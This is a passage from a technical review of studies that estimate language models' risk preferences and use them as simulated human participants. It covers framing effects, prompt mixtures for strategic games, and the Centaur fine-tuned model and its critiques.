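The estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.01 for the Llama model and Qwen2.5 7B to 4.0 for GPT-5 Mini. Taken literally, the Qwen estimates mean that a loss of 100 dollars weighs less than a gain of one cent. Yet Qwen2.5 7B passed both criteria, with an average error of under 5 points. A fit can predict well overall and still give an implausible value for a parameter, especially one like loss aversion, which affects only seven of the 35 lotteries.

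Both 0.01 and 4.0 also appear to be the limits of the range the fitting program searched, since no estimate or confidence interval goes beyond them. An estimate at a limit usually means that the fit was still improving when the search stopped, and that a wider range would have produced a different number. Wang and colleagues attribute the two lowest values to irregular choices, and GPT-5 Mini's 4.0 is equally suspect.

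A parameter can also end up at a limit because it has almost no effect on the fit. Wang and colleagues' formula for choice probability has no counterpart to Buchanan and Foster's $\kappa$, which lets some models respond more weakly to utility than others. If a model's choices look random, the program can reproduce them only by making the utilities nearly equal, which it can do by shrinking $\sigma$. At a $\sigma$ of 0.01, a gain of 5 dollars has a value of 1.02 and a gain of 1,700 dollars has a value of 1.08. Losses are then nearly equal too, and any value of $\lambda$ fits about as well as any other.

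The reported confidence intervals can be narrow even when the formula fits poorly. For the Llama model, the interval for $\lambda$ runs only from 0.01 to 0.125, although the formula failed both tests of fit. The researchers obtained the intervals by simulating new answers from the fitted formula, a method that assumes the formula is right.

### Replacing numbers with phrases

Wang and colleagues then replaced the probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". The probability that matches a phrase differs between models, so they measured it separately for each one. They offered the model a choice between a stated chance of winning 100 dollars and a "highly likely" win of the same amount, and varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% to find the point at which the model chose each option half the time. For "highly likely" this point was 95% for Qwen2.5 32B and 55% for Qwen2.5 14B. People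 put it at 90%.

For each probability in the lotteries, the researchers picked a phrase to which the model assigns a similar probability. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, assigns 26% to "somewhat unlikely" and 55% to "highly likely". These don't add up to 100%, so the researchers divided each by their sum and got 32% and 68%, close to the original 30% and 70%.

They re-estimated the parameters of the five open-weight models in four rounds. Here are the estimates of loss aversion.

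| Model | Numbers only | Phrases in safer option, gains only | Phrases in safer option | Phrases in riskier option | Phrases in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

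The estimate of $\lambda$ for Qwen2.5 7B moved from its lower limit, 0.01, to its upper limit, 4.00. In two of the rounds, $\sigma$ fell to 0.01, the formula did no better than coin-flipping, and the confidence interval for $\lambda$ covered the whole range between those limits. The choices were therefore not enough to determine $\lambda$, and the change is not evidence that the model became loss averse. The Llama estimate never moved, but it can't be counted as stable because it was stuck at a limit.

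In the first round of phrases, the seven coin tosses still used numbers. They are the only lotteries with losses, yet Mistral's estimated loss aversion fell from 0.57 to 0.01. Either the estimate shifted because the program fits all three parameters together, or the model treated the coin tosses differently after seeing the reworded lotteries, since the prompts included some of its earlier decisions.

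The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave the steadiest results, and its $\sigma$ stayed between 0.56 and 0.65. But its loss aversion ranged from 0.95 to 2.01, much wider than the gap between its original estimate and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.50. In the choice between the two coin tosses, the estimates from the numerical prompts imply that it takes the large toss 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the estimates from the round with phrases in the riskier option.

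The probability-weighting parameter $\gamma$ also changed. For Qwen2.5 14B, it rose from 0.90 to 1.74 when both options used phrases, so a 10% chance is weighted as 12% at the first value and as 2% at the second. The wording also affected whether a model passed the test of fit. The Llama model's $R^2$ was below the threshold with numbers (0.09) but well above it with phrases in both options (0.34).

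Re-estimation therefore failed for $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ in most of these models, but some of the failure may come from how phrases were matched to numbers. For Qwen2.5 32B, the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% correspond to 32% and 68% after the division. Wang and colleagues used the adjusted values when they re-estimated the parameters, but that helps only if the model makes the same adjustment. Qwen2.5 7B seemed to read "likely" as 5% and "unlikely" as 20%, which is hard to accept because it makes "likely" the less probable of the two. A model that avoids vague odds will accept a small stated chance in place of a "likely" one, however it interprets the word. An earlier set of phrases had worked even worse, with the same model preferring a 15% chance of 100 dollars to an option described as "extremely certain".

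Avoiding vague odds is not obviously a mistake either, because a vague phrase conveys less information than a number. A stricter test of invariance needs two descriptions with exactly the same content.

### The same odds as success or failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their advice when a chance of success is reworded as the equivalent chance of failure. For example, an investment with a 60% chance of a good result has a 40% chance of not having one. The researchers had GPT-5 draft 288 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, then selected and refined 240 of them. One is about whether to put 8,000 dollars of savings into a friend's company. Each scenario came with four probabilities of success. The *gain frame* gave the chance of success and the *loss frame* gave the chance of failure. The model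 had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answer differed between the success and failure frames in 32.4% of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B changed its answer least often (21.6%) and GPT-4o mini most often (63.3%). Only 0.6% of cases were reversals between "yes" and "no", and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 92% of all changes, the model moved from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned failure instead of success.

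A single answer per frame can't show how much of the disagreement between frames is sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore took three of the models and 32 of the scenarios, rewrote the prompts in a conversational style and ran each one three times. Two answers to the same frame disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for an answer to the gain frame and an answer to the loss frame.

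The comparison works because it includes the same noise on both sides. Let $g_k$ be the probability of answer $k$ in the gain frame and $l_k$ its probability in the loss frame. Two answers to the gain frame disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k g_k^2$, and likewise for the loss frame. Two answers from different frames disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k g_k l_k$. Subtracting the average disagreement within frames from the disagreement between them leaves

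$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (g_k - l_k)^2,$$

which is zero only if the frame has no effect on the probabilities. In the study the difference was 27 percentage points. Noise alone, however large, would have left it near zero.

Because the researchers set the temperature to zero, a small shift in the logits can turn "uncertain" into "no" when the two are nearly tied. The 27 points therefore do not measure how strongly the frame affects a model's scores. A researcher with access to the logits could tell such near ties from large shifts.

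Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the disagreement between frames to 6.7%. This is useful for someone building an advice service, but it does not show that the models became less sensitive to framing, because in Zhang and colleagues' example the gain and loss versions become the same sentence. Any remaining disagreement is then noise between repeats. Telling the models to look past the phrasing, which left the two frames in place, reduced the disagreement only to 22.8%.

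### Same payoffs, different stories

The effect of a frame also depends on the story around it. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, all since superseded, a choice between 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2. All three options have the same average payoff. The points stood for territory, market share, career advancement or a lead in a championship game, and each story had a gain and a loss version.

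Prospect theory predicts more gambling in the loss version than in the gain version. In the championship story, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% in the gain version. In the company merger story, the safe option's share hardly changed (66% and 62%). In the career story, the effect reversed in all five models, with 87% choosing the safe option in the loss version and 42% in the gain version. A single set of parameters cannot produce all three patterns, because the numbers are the same in every story.

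The championship result is weak evidence against invariance, however, because the two versions describe different situations. The score is level in one, and the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other. A coach that far behind has good reason to gamble. Payne's border dispute is closer to a pure rewording because the options offer the same territory and only the introduction changes, from presenting an opportunity to presenting a threat. The share choosing to negotiate fell from 68% in the gain version to 25% in the loss version. In a French translation it fell from 40% to 25%, so the framing effect was about a third as large.

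Payne also gave two of the models the problem in mathematical notation, without any story, and the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 nearly always answered that the options were equivalent, and when they had to pick one, they always took the certain payoff. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. But o3's explanations mention a linear value function, which seems to have been given in the problem. If so, the prompt specified how to value the outcomes, and the models only had to calculate the answer.

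The influence of the prompt's language was already visible in 2023. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum later, in 22 languages. ("Tokens" here were an imaginary currency.) They wanted to estimate a yearly discount rate $\delta$, where a reward $r$ that arrives $d$ months from now is worth

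$$\frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}.$$

GPT-3.5's choices did not change with the interest rate, even when it rose from 5% to 200% a year, so no discount rate could describe them. GPT-4's choices did change with the rate, but it chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian.

Goli and Singh examined whether GPT-4's discount rate varies with a language's grammar. German speakers can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while English usually requires a future form such as "will go". Earlier research had found that speakers of languages like German save more and plan further ahead, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Its discount rate had a 95% confidence interval of 1.72 to 1.95 in the German-like languages and 1.95 to 2.21 in the others. If the true rates were 1.8 and 2.1, GPT-4 would usually wait an extra year for 3,000 tokens instead of taking the 1,000 in the first group of languages,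 but would usually take the 1,000 in the second.

Both rates are far above human rates, which were below 1 in all the studies that Goli and Singh cite. When GPT-4 had to explain its thinking before choosing, the intervals fell to 1.21–1.37 and 1.30–1.47. Asking for an explanation therefore changed the estimate more than the type of language did.

### One ordering or several

A fitted parameter may change with the wording because the language model has no single preference to measure. Random utility models usually assume one ranking of the options plus independent noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

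Suppose a model's answers come from a cautious ranking 60% of the time (safe, then medium, then risky) and from a bolder one 40% of the time (medium, then risky, then safe). Safe beats medium in 60% of comparisons, and medium beats risky in all of them. With one ranking and independent, equally large noise, safe should then beat risky at least as often as medium does, which is always. In fact it does so only 60% of the time. In symbols, if $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, and both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least one half, then one ranking requires

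$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}).$$

This is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles, which most of Buchanan and Foster's models satisfied.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, their choices departed from a single ranking by more than noise could explain. The departures remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one option order at a time, so averaging over prompts did not cause them.

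The researchers then fitted a formula with up to five rankings and tested it on pairs of items they had left out of the fitting. In most cases it predicted these at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed for the same model varied with the type of item. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for the jokes.

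If this holds for lotteries, which Chawla and colleagues did not test, a fitted $\lambda$ could be an average of a cautious ranking and a bold one, and a new wording could change it by altering how much each contributes. That would explain why a model can answer consistently under any one wording and still give different estimates of $\lambda$ under different wordings.

Several rankings need not mean several sets of values, though. Multiple rankings also appeared for cities and isotopes, where the questions have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items, and they claim only that the models behave as if they had more than one ranking.

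### "People do it too"

People's choices also depend on framing, which is partly why Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory. Economists still speak of human loss aversion, so it may seem unfair to require a model's fitted parameter to stay the same when the wording changes.

For a researcher who wants to predict people, this reply is correct. A simulated participant that ignored the difference between gains and losses would predict them badly. Even GPT-4's greater patience in German-like languages could improve its predictions, if it reflects a real difference between speakers. But the same result is evidence against the claim that GPT-4 has a discount rate of its own. Human estimates can be unstable too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds that people's risk aversion differs between choosing lotteries and pricing them. This may be a reason to trust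 the human estimates less, but it doesn't make the model's estimate more stable.

The reply shows that invariance, as stated, is too strong a requirement. In prospect theory, a frame can change the reference point without changing the parameters. With the human values above, a person prefers a sure gain of 50 dollars to an even chance of 100, because 13.8 is more than 0.45 × 21.9. If the outcomes are losses, both sides turn negative and she prefers the gamble. Her choice changes, while $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ stay the same. A better premise is that choices change only where the theory predicts they will. The argument then depends mainly on re-estimation, where the evidence from Wang and colleagues is most damaging because $\lambda$ changed even though the amounts and the reference point stayed the same.

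People's $\lambda$ might also change if they read "highly likely" instead of a number. Wang and colleagues did not run the experiment on people and make no claim about the difference.

A model can lack a bias that people have and still react to details that people ignore. Simulated participants in HumanStudy-Bench often failed to show the classic framing effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the instructions said "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", which few people would probably do.

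To distinguish a humanlike framing effect from general sensitivity to wording, a researcher needs to measure how each rewording affects both people and the model. Suppose a loss frame raises the share of gambles by 20 percentage points in people, while changing "choose" to "select" has no effect. The same two changes shift the share by 18 and 1 points in one model, and by 18 and 15 points in another (all figures invented). A researcher who tested only gain and loss frames would rate the models equally human, and would miss that the second also responds to a change of verb that doesn't affect people.

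Ge and colleagues used a suitable design for the model's side of such a study, crossing the same three pairs of gambles with gain and loss frames, both option orders, and either stated probabilities or a list of past payoffs. On the human side, people would need to be randomly assigned to the versions, including those that should make no difference. Showing that a rewording shifts people's choices by less than about 5 percentage points takes roughly 770 people per version, which may be why researchers so often assume, without checking, that people ignore a detail.

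Some of the frames should also be new. Many textbooks describe gain and loss framing, so a model could reproduce the effect from those descriptions. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for such copying with two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tanas. The prompt states that they have equal value but that people tend to treat them differently, then asks the model to choose for itself between a lottery and a safe amount in one of the currencies. The researchers lower the safe amount to 80% and then 50% of the lottery's average payoff to see how much a model gives up for a currency it has no reason to favour. If mentioning a human bias is enough to make a model show it, a match on a famous framing effect is weak evidence that the model weighs gains and losses as people do. A match on a frame that researchers first tried on people after the model's training data ended would be stronger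 evidence.

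## Learning a task's peculiarities in place of a general preference

A parameter may describe only one task even if its estimate stays the same however that task is worded. Suppose a researcher estimates a model's risk aversion from lotteries and gets the same number under every wording. If the number reflects a general preference, it should also help her predict how the model invests and how much insurance it buys. But it may only summarise a habit that works for lotteries, such as picking whichever option has the better odds. A persona prompt that makes simulated participants match human data can likewise fail on other tasks. Both problems are examples of *overfitting*, which means fitting peculiarities of the available data that do not recur elsewhere.

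### Three prompts for one dictator game

The usual safeguard against overfitting is a *train-test split*, in which the researcher chooses a prompt using a random part of the human answers and tests it on the rest. But a prompt can pass this test without capturing a general preference. Manning and Horton imagine two prompts for a 20-dollar dictator game, one to choose randomly between 6 and 9 dollars and the other "You are self-interested but fair." If all the human gifts are between 6 and 9 dollars, the held-out ones are too, so the first prompt passes. The second also passes if it happens to produce the same gifts.

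Adding more people would not help. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of people's answers in game $g$, and $Q_g(\theta)$ the distribution of simulated answers under prompt $\theta$. A split within the 20-dollar game estimates the distance between $P_{20}$ and $Q_{20}(\theta)$, but the researcher needs the distance between $P_5$ and $Q_5(\theta)$ to predict a 5-dollar game. Two prompts with the same $Q_{20}$ get the same score on the split, even if they would produce different answers in the 5-dollar game.

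Testing on the 5-dollar game, where people in the example give 1 or 2 dollars, rules out the random-number prompt but would not rule out every overfitted one. The prompt "You give about a third of the money" does reasonably well at both stakes. But in this example, Manning and Horton want to predict choices in a public goods game. Three players with 5 dollars each can put any part of their money into a pot, and the experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally. Each dollar a player puts in returns one dollar to her and gives each of the others a dollar. Contributing costs her nothing, so someone who is self-interested but fair has good reason to contribute all 5 dollars, whereas a player following the one-third rule would contribute less than 2. To distinguish a motive from a rule of thumb, the researcher needs a test game in which the two imply different choices.

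Many prompts lead a model to produce numbers between 6 and 9, and a researcher who searches through enough of them may keep finding prompts that fit one game but fail on the next. Manning and Horton reduce this risk by considering only prompts that express a theory of why people choose as they do.

### Levels of reasoning in the 11–20 game

Their main test starts from a game that Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, a player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. Economists call the number of steps down from 20 the player's *level*. Of the 108 students who played, 62% requested 17 or 18 (levels 3 and 2).

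Without further instructions, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which describe levels of reasoning, and searched for the mixture that best matched the students. The prompt "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" received 47% of the weight. A prompt covering levels 0 to 5 received 34%, and most of the rest went to a prompt for picking low numbers at random.

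They measured the remaining error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P$ is the human distribution and $Q$ the simulated one. It is zero if the two are identical, and large if people often give answers that the simulation rarely produces. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3.

For comparison, the researchers fitted three sets of prompts that have nothing to do with strategic reasoning. The first set used 20 historical figures. The fitting procedure put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, and the error was still 2.16. The second set used Myers-Briggs personality types and left an error of 2.36. The third set had ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number. A mixture of these can reproduce any distribution, so the error was zero.

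Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants of the game. In one, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels, so lowering a request further doesn't reduce the payment. In the other, a player who requests 20 also gets the bonus if the other player requests 11. The students' most common request was 19 in both variants. The mixture of reasoning levels, still with its original weights, cut the plain model's error from 0.93 to 0.15 in the first variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the second. All three comparison sets did worse than the plain model. The "always pick" prompts had fitted the original game perfectly but could only produce the same answers in the variants.

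Manning and Horton then designed four new games, with choices from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. They preregistered the simulations and ran them before recruiting 955 online workers, who played for points that could earn them money. The mixture's error was 53% to 73% lower than the plain model's. In two of the games, it predicted the workers' choices better than the students' answers to the corresponding original games did. No comparison set beat the plain model in more than two of the four games.

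The theory may not explain all of the improvement over plain GPT-4o. The strategic prompts also told the model that it was a human being with biases and had it reason through several scenarios before answering, while the plain model had no additional instructions. A plain model that also reasoned first would have been a more informative comparison. The new games are better evidence than the good fit to the original game, which is unsurprising because Arad and Rubinstein had already concluded that most of their students reasoned at levels 0 to 3.

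The researchers repeated the procedure for games about sharing money and report substantial improvements there too. This time they tuned numbers in the prompt, such as the weight on a player's own payoff. This reverses the usual parameter fitting, because the researcher puts the preference parameter into the model and adjusts it until the model's choices match people's.

### 1,500 games from a family of 883,320

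Because four hand-picked games might happen to suit the method, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, and the size and rule of the bonus. In one such game, players might each pick a number from 5 to 14, receive that number minus two in points, and both get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 3. Players compete for the bonus in some games and can earn it together in others.

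The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, so each game had about three players. The simulated players used the mixture that Manning and Horton had fitted to the original 11–20 game months earlier.

For each human choice, the researchers divided the probability the mixture assigned it by the probability a rival prediction assigned it. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios.

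| Rival prediction | Typical probability ratio in favour of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 |

A ratio of 1.54 means, for example, that the mixture gave a probability of 15.4% to a choice that plain GPT-4o gave 10%. In the *cognitive hierarchy model*, players at the lowest level pick at random, and players at each higher level choose the best response to a blend of all the levels below them. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only her own strategy. A single human choice with a predicted probability of zero would make the average infinite, so Manning and Horton blended 20% random play into all the predictions except those of the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random play.

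The even guess in the last row came closest to the mixture. By these figures, it predicted better than Nash equilibrium (by a factor of about 1.13), the cognitive hierarchy model (1.21) and plain GPT-4o (1.26), so much of the mixture's advantage over these three comes from their doing worse than an even guess. In absolute terms, 24% of people chose the number that the mixture rated most likely, compared with about 9% for an even guess. With three players per game, it isn't possible to tell from the data how much better any prediction could have been.

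Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations, and Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. Preregistration limited their freedom to pick favourable results, but they added the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model later, after readers suggested it.

Because they drew the games at random, the average for the sample is an unbiased estimate for the whole family, just as a random poll is for an electorate. Let $\Lambda_x$ be the mixture's true advantage in game $x$, measured as an average log ratio, $m_x$ the number of people who play it, and $V_x$ the variance of the log ratio between players. The variance of the estimate from $n$ games is then

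$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\Lambda_x) + E\left[\frac{V_x}{m_x}\right]\right).$$

More players per game reduce only the second term, whereas more games reduce both. Three players in each of 1,490 games therefore give a better estimate of the average across the family than 1,000 players in each of four. The result holds even if different motives govern different games. It also holds if GPT-4o had encountered some of the games in training, because any advantage from that leakage is part of the average being estimated.

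The guarantee covers an average, so the mixture may still do badly in a particular game. It did no better than plain GPT-4o in about 28% of the sampled games, though with so few players some of those results are chance. The guarantee also applies only to GPT-4o with these prompts and the kind of people who took part, and does not extend to games outside the family, such as dictator games or lotteries.

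Even within the family, the weighting differs from the intended one, perhaps by more than a little. Seven of the eleven bonus rules account for about 30% of the distinct games, but Manning and Horton's reported sampling probabilities imply that these rules supplied about 60% of the draws. They describe this as a very minor miscalculation. It probably does not change the conclusion, because the mixture was not significantly worse than any rival under any bonus rule, but equal weighting would shift the ratios in the table somewhat.

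### Training on human choices

Researchers can fine-tune the model on human choices instead of searching for a better prompt. If the choices come from enough different experiments, the peculiarities of any one experiment should matter less. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented the best-known model of this kind, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into text and trained the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice.

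The first test of Centaur used the 10% of participants left out of its training. This was again a split within each experiment, with new people but familiar tasks. Three further tests used experiments absent from the training data. The first gave a familiar task a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. The second was a *bandit* task, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs. It had three machines, while the bandits in the training data had either two or more than three. The third used logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test, and the training data contained no logical reasoning.

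The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice a person made, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for lotteries.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
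| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Fine-tuning helped in every test, including those with new experiments. But the new story and the extra slot machine are close to the training data, much like the 5-dollar version of a 20-dollar game. Logical reasoning is further from the training data, and Centaur's 19% there is no better than the 20% from an even guess among five options, the usual number on the Law School Admission Test.

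Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. When they trained a model on some conditions of a study and tested it on the others, its match with human answers improved by 71%. The gain was much smaller for studies that were entirely new to the model. Some of what a model learns from human data is therefore specific to the studies in its training set.

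### What Centaur learned from participants' earlier choices

The text Centaur receives when predicting a choice usually includes the participant's earlier choices. People have habits, such as repeating their last answer, and a model can predict choices from these habits without using the task. Xie and Zhu find in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat those models when the prompt contained no task, and it did poorly on other tasks once the earlier choices were removed.

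Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three related tests on the four tasks where Centaur had performed best. In one of these tasks, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from the points they receive. In the first test, Liu and Ding removed the instructions. In the second, they removed everything except the participant's key presses, and in the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

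Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks when given no instructions or the misleading instruction, and in two tasks when given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. But Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it makes some use of the rest of the prompt.

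The misleading order is not a decisive test, because the prompt still contained the record of a real participant who had never received that order and often pressed other keys. Anyone asked to predict her next choice would reasonably conclude that she was ignoring the order. Giving the record more weight than the instructions is sensible when forecasting, but it is a serious fault in a simulated participant, because experimenters often change the instructions to see how behaviour responds.

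A simulated participant also has no human record to follow, so it has to continue from its own choices. If a person presses the left key 50 times and then, when the left option stops paying, presses the right key 50 times, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice gets 98 of her last 99 choices right. If the same rule had to generate the choices itself, it would press the first key forever.

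Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested for this difference between predicting and generating behaviour. In a task where the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through, Centaur predicted choices better than plain Llama. But when each model played alone, Centaur adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The benchmark data in this task came from a standard learning formula, so the result does not compare Centaur directly with people.

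The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, a two-machine bandit, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own play did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had no training on this test and made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

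Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task alone, with more favourable results. It earned an average of 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine. The average rewards are compatible with Namazova and colleagues' finding, because an average can match even if a difference between conditions is missing, but the exploration results are harder to reconcile with it. In the *two-step task*, simulated participants, like people, ranged from those who planned ahead to those who repeated whatever had been rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is critical of Centaur but accepts that this reproduces the structure of human errors.

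Centaur also lacks some human limits. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) reports that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory task and could respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues argue that the original study did not test the model severely enough, and that even successful predictions would not explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

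A researcher who only wants to predict people can set aside the objection about explanation. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts protein structures without modelling how proteins fold. The 256 digits are still a problem for such a researcher, because they mean that a good match on short lists did not carry over to long ones. Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's criticism but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

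Centaur may still be useful when its results are checked against human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten held-out human experiments, and report that theories from simulated data can generalise to people. Such tests can expose theories that are wrong because of Centaur's peculiarities.

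### Risk attitudes across tasks in people

Requiring a model to show the same risk aversion in every task may set a higher standard than people can meet. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues studied people's consistency in 2017 with 39 measures of risk taking. These included questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlations were 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. Even at a correlation of 0.20, one measure accounts for only 4% of the variation in another.

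Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor, a tendency that runs through the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor captured 61% of the variation their statistical model explained. When 109 people were tested again six months later, their scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. Choices between lotteries also had a separate factor, so they partly reflect something specific to lotteries, even though economists often use them to measure risk aversion in general.

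A stable general factor is compatible with weak correlations because averaging many measures removes much of what is peculiar to each. If $k$ measures have an average correlation of $r$, the reliability of their combined score is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With 39 measures and an average correlation of 0.1 between them, the reliability of the combined score is 0.81, even though any single measure would be a poor guide to the general tendency.

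Some of the weak agreement is due to noise. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* examined 358 risk measures and found that behavioural tasks gave considerably less stable results over time than the other kinds of measure. Noise lowers the correlation between tasks. To take invented figures, if two underlying tendencies have a correlation of 0.4 and each task has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.2.

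These results mean that simulated participants should not be too consistent if researchers want to use them to predict people. If each persona had one level of risk aversion and applied it everywhere, a silicon sample would show strong correlations between tasks that correlate only weakly in people. Li and Ji's models made this kind of error, linking belief in climate change to action much more closely than people do.

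A researcher who wants to measure a model's own preferences should name the task along with the parameter. Buchanan and Foster's $\beta$ measures risk aversion in choices between two portfolios. If it fails to predict how the same model buys insurance, the model is not necessarily less coherent than a person. But the researcher has less reason than a psychologist to blame the failure on noise, because she can repeat a prompt thousands of times or read the logits. Any disagreement that remains must come from the tasks or from how she presents them.

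The human correlations also describe differences between people, and the equivalent for models would compare how a set of models ranks on each task. Buchanan and Foster tested only twelve models, several of them from the same company, and with twelve models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. To learn about a single model, the researcher can adapt Manning and Horton's design. She defines a family of tasks whose answers should depend on risk aversion, draws some at random, and uses the parameter from the portfolio choices to predict the model's answers. She then compares these predictions with a guess that gives every answer equal probability and with the predictions of a parameter fitted directly to the new tasks. If the portfolio parameter predicts nearly as well as the fitted one, she has evidence that both measure the same preference.

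This test requires a parameter that is stable within the task used to estimate it. Ministral's $\beta$, for example, changed so much with the wording of the portfolio prompt that a researcher would not know which value to use for the insurance task.

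## Using simulated participants to pilot and optimize a design

How accurate a simulation must be to help a researcher prepare an experiment depends on what she uses it for.

| Job | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|
| Finding faulty questions | Some of the ways in which people could misread a question |
| Predicting the size of an effect | The size itself |
| Choosing among treatments | Which treatments work better than others |
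| Choosing questions that reveal a hidden parameter | How often each type of person gives each answer |

### Finding faulty questions

Survey designers usually try a draft on a few people and ask how they understood it. If 10% of people misread a question, a pilot with six participants has only a 47% chance of including at least one of them. A pilot with 30 participants raises the chance to 96%, but the interviews take longer.

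Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, present a tool that tests draft questions on 50 simulated participants and checks whether they disagree about what the questions mean. They argue that the simulated participants don't have to resemble real ones, because a question with several incompatible readings is faulty wherever the readings come from.

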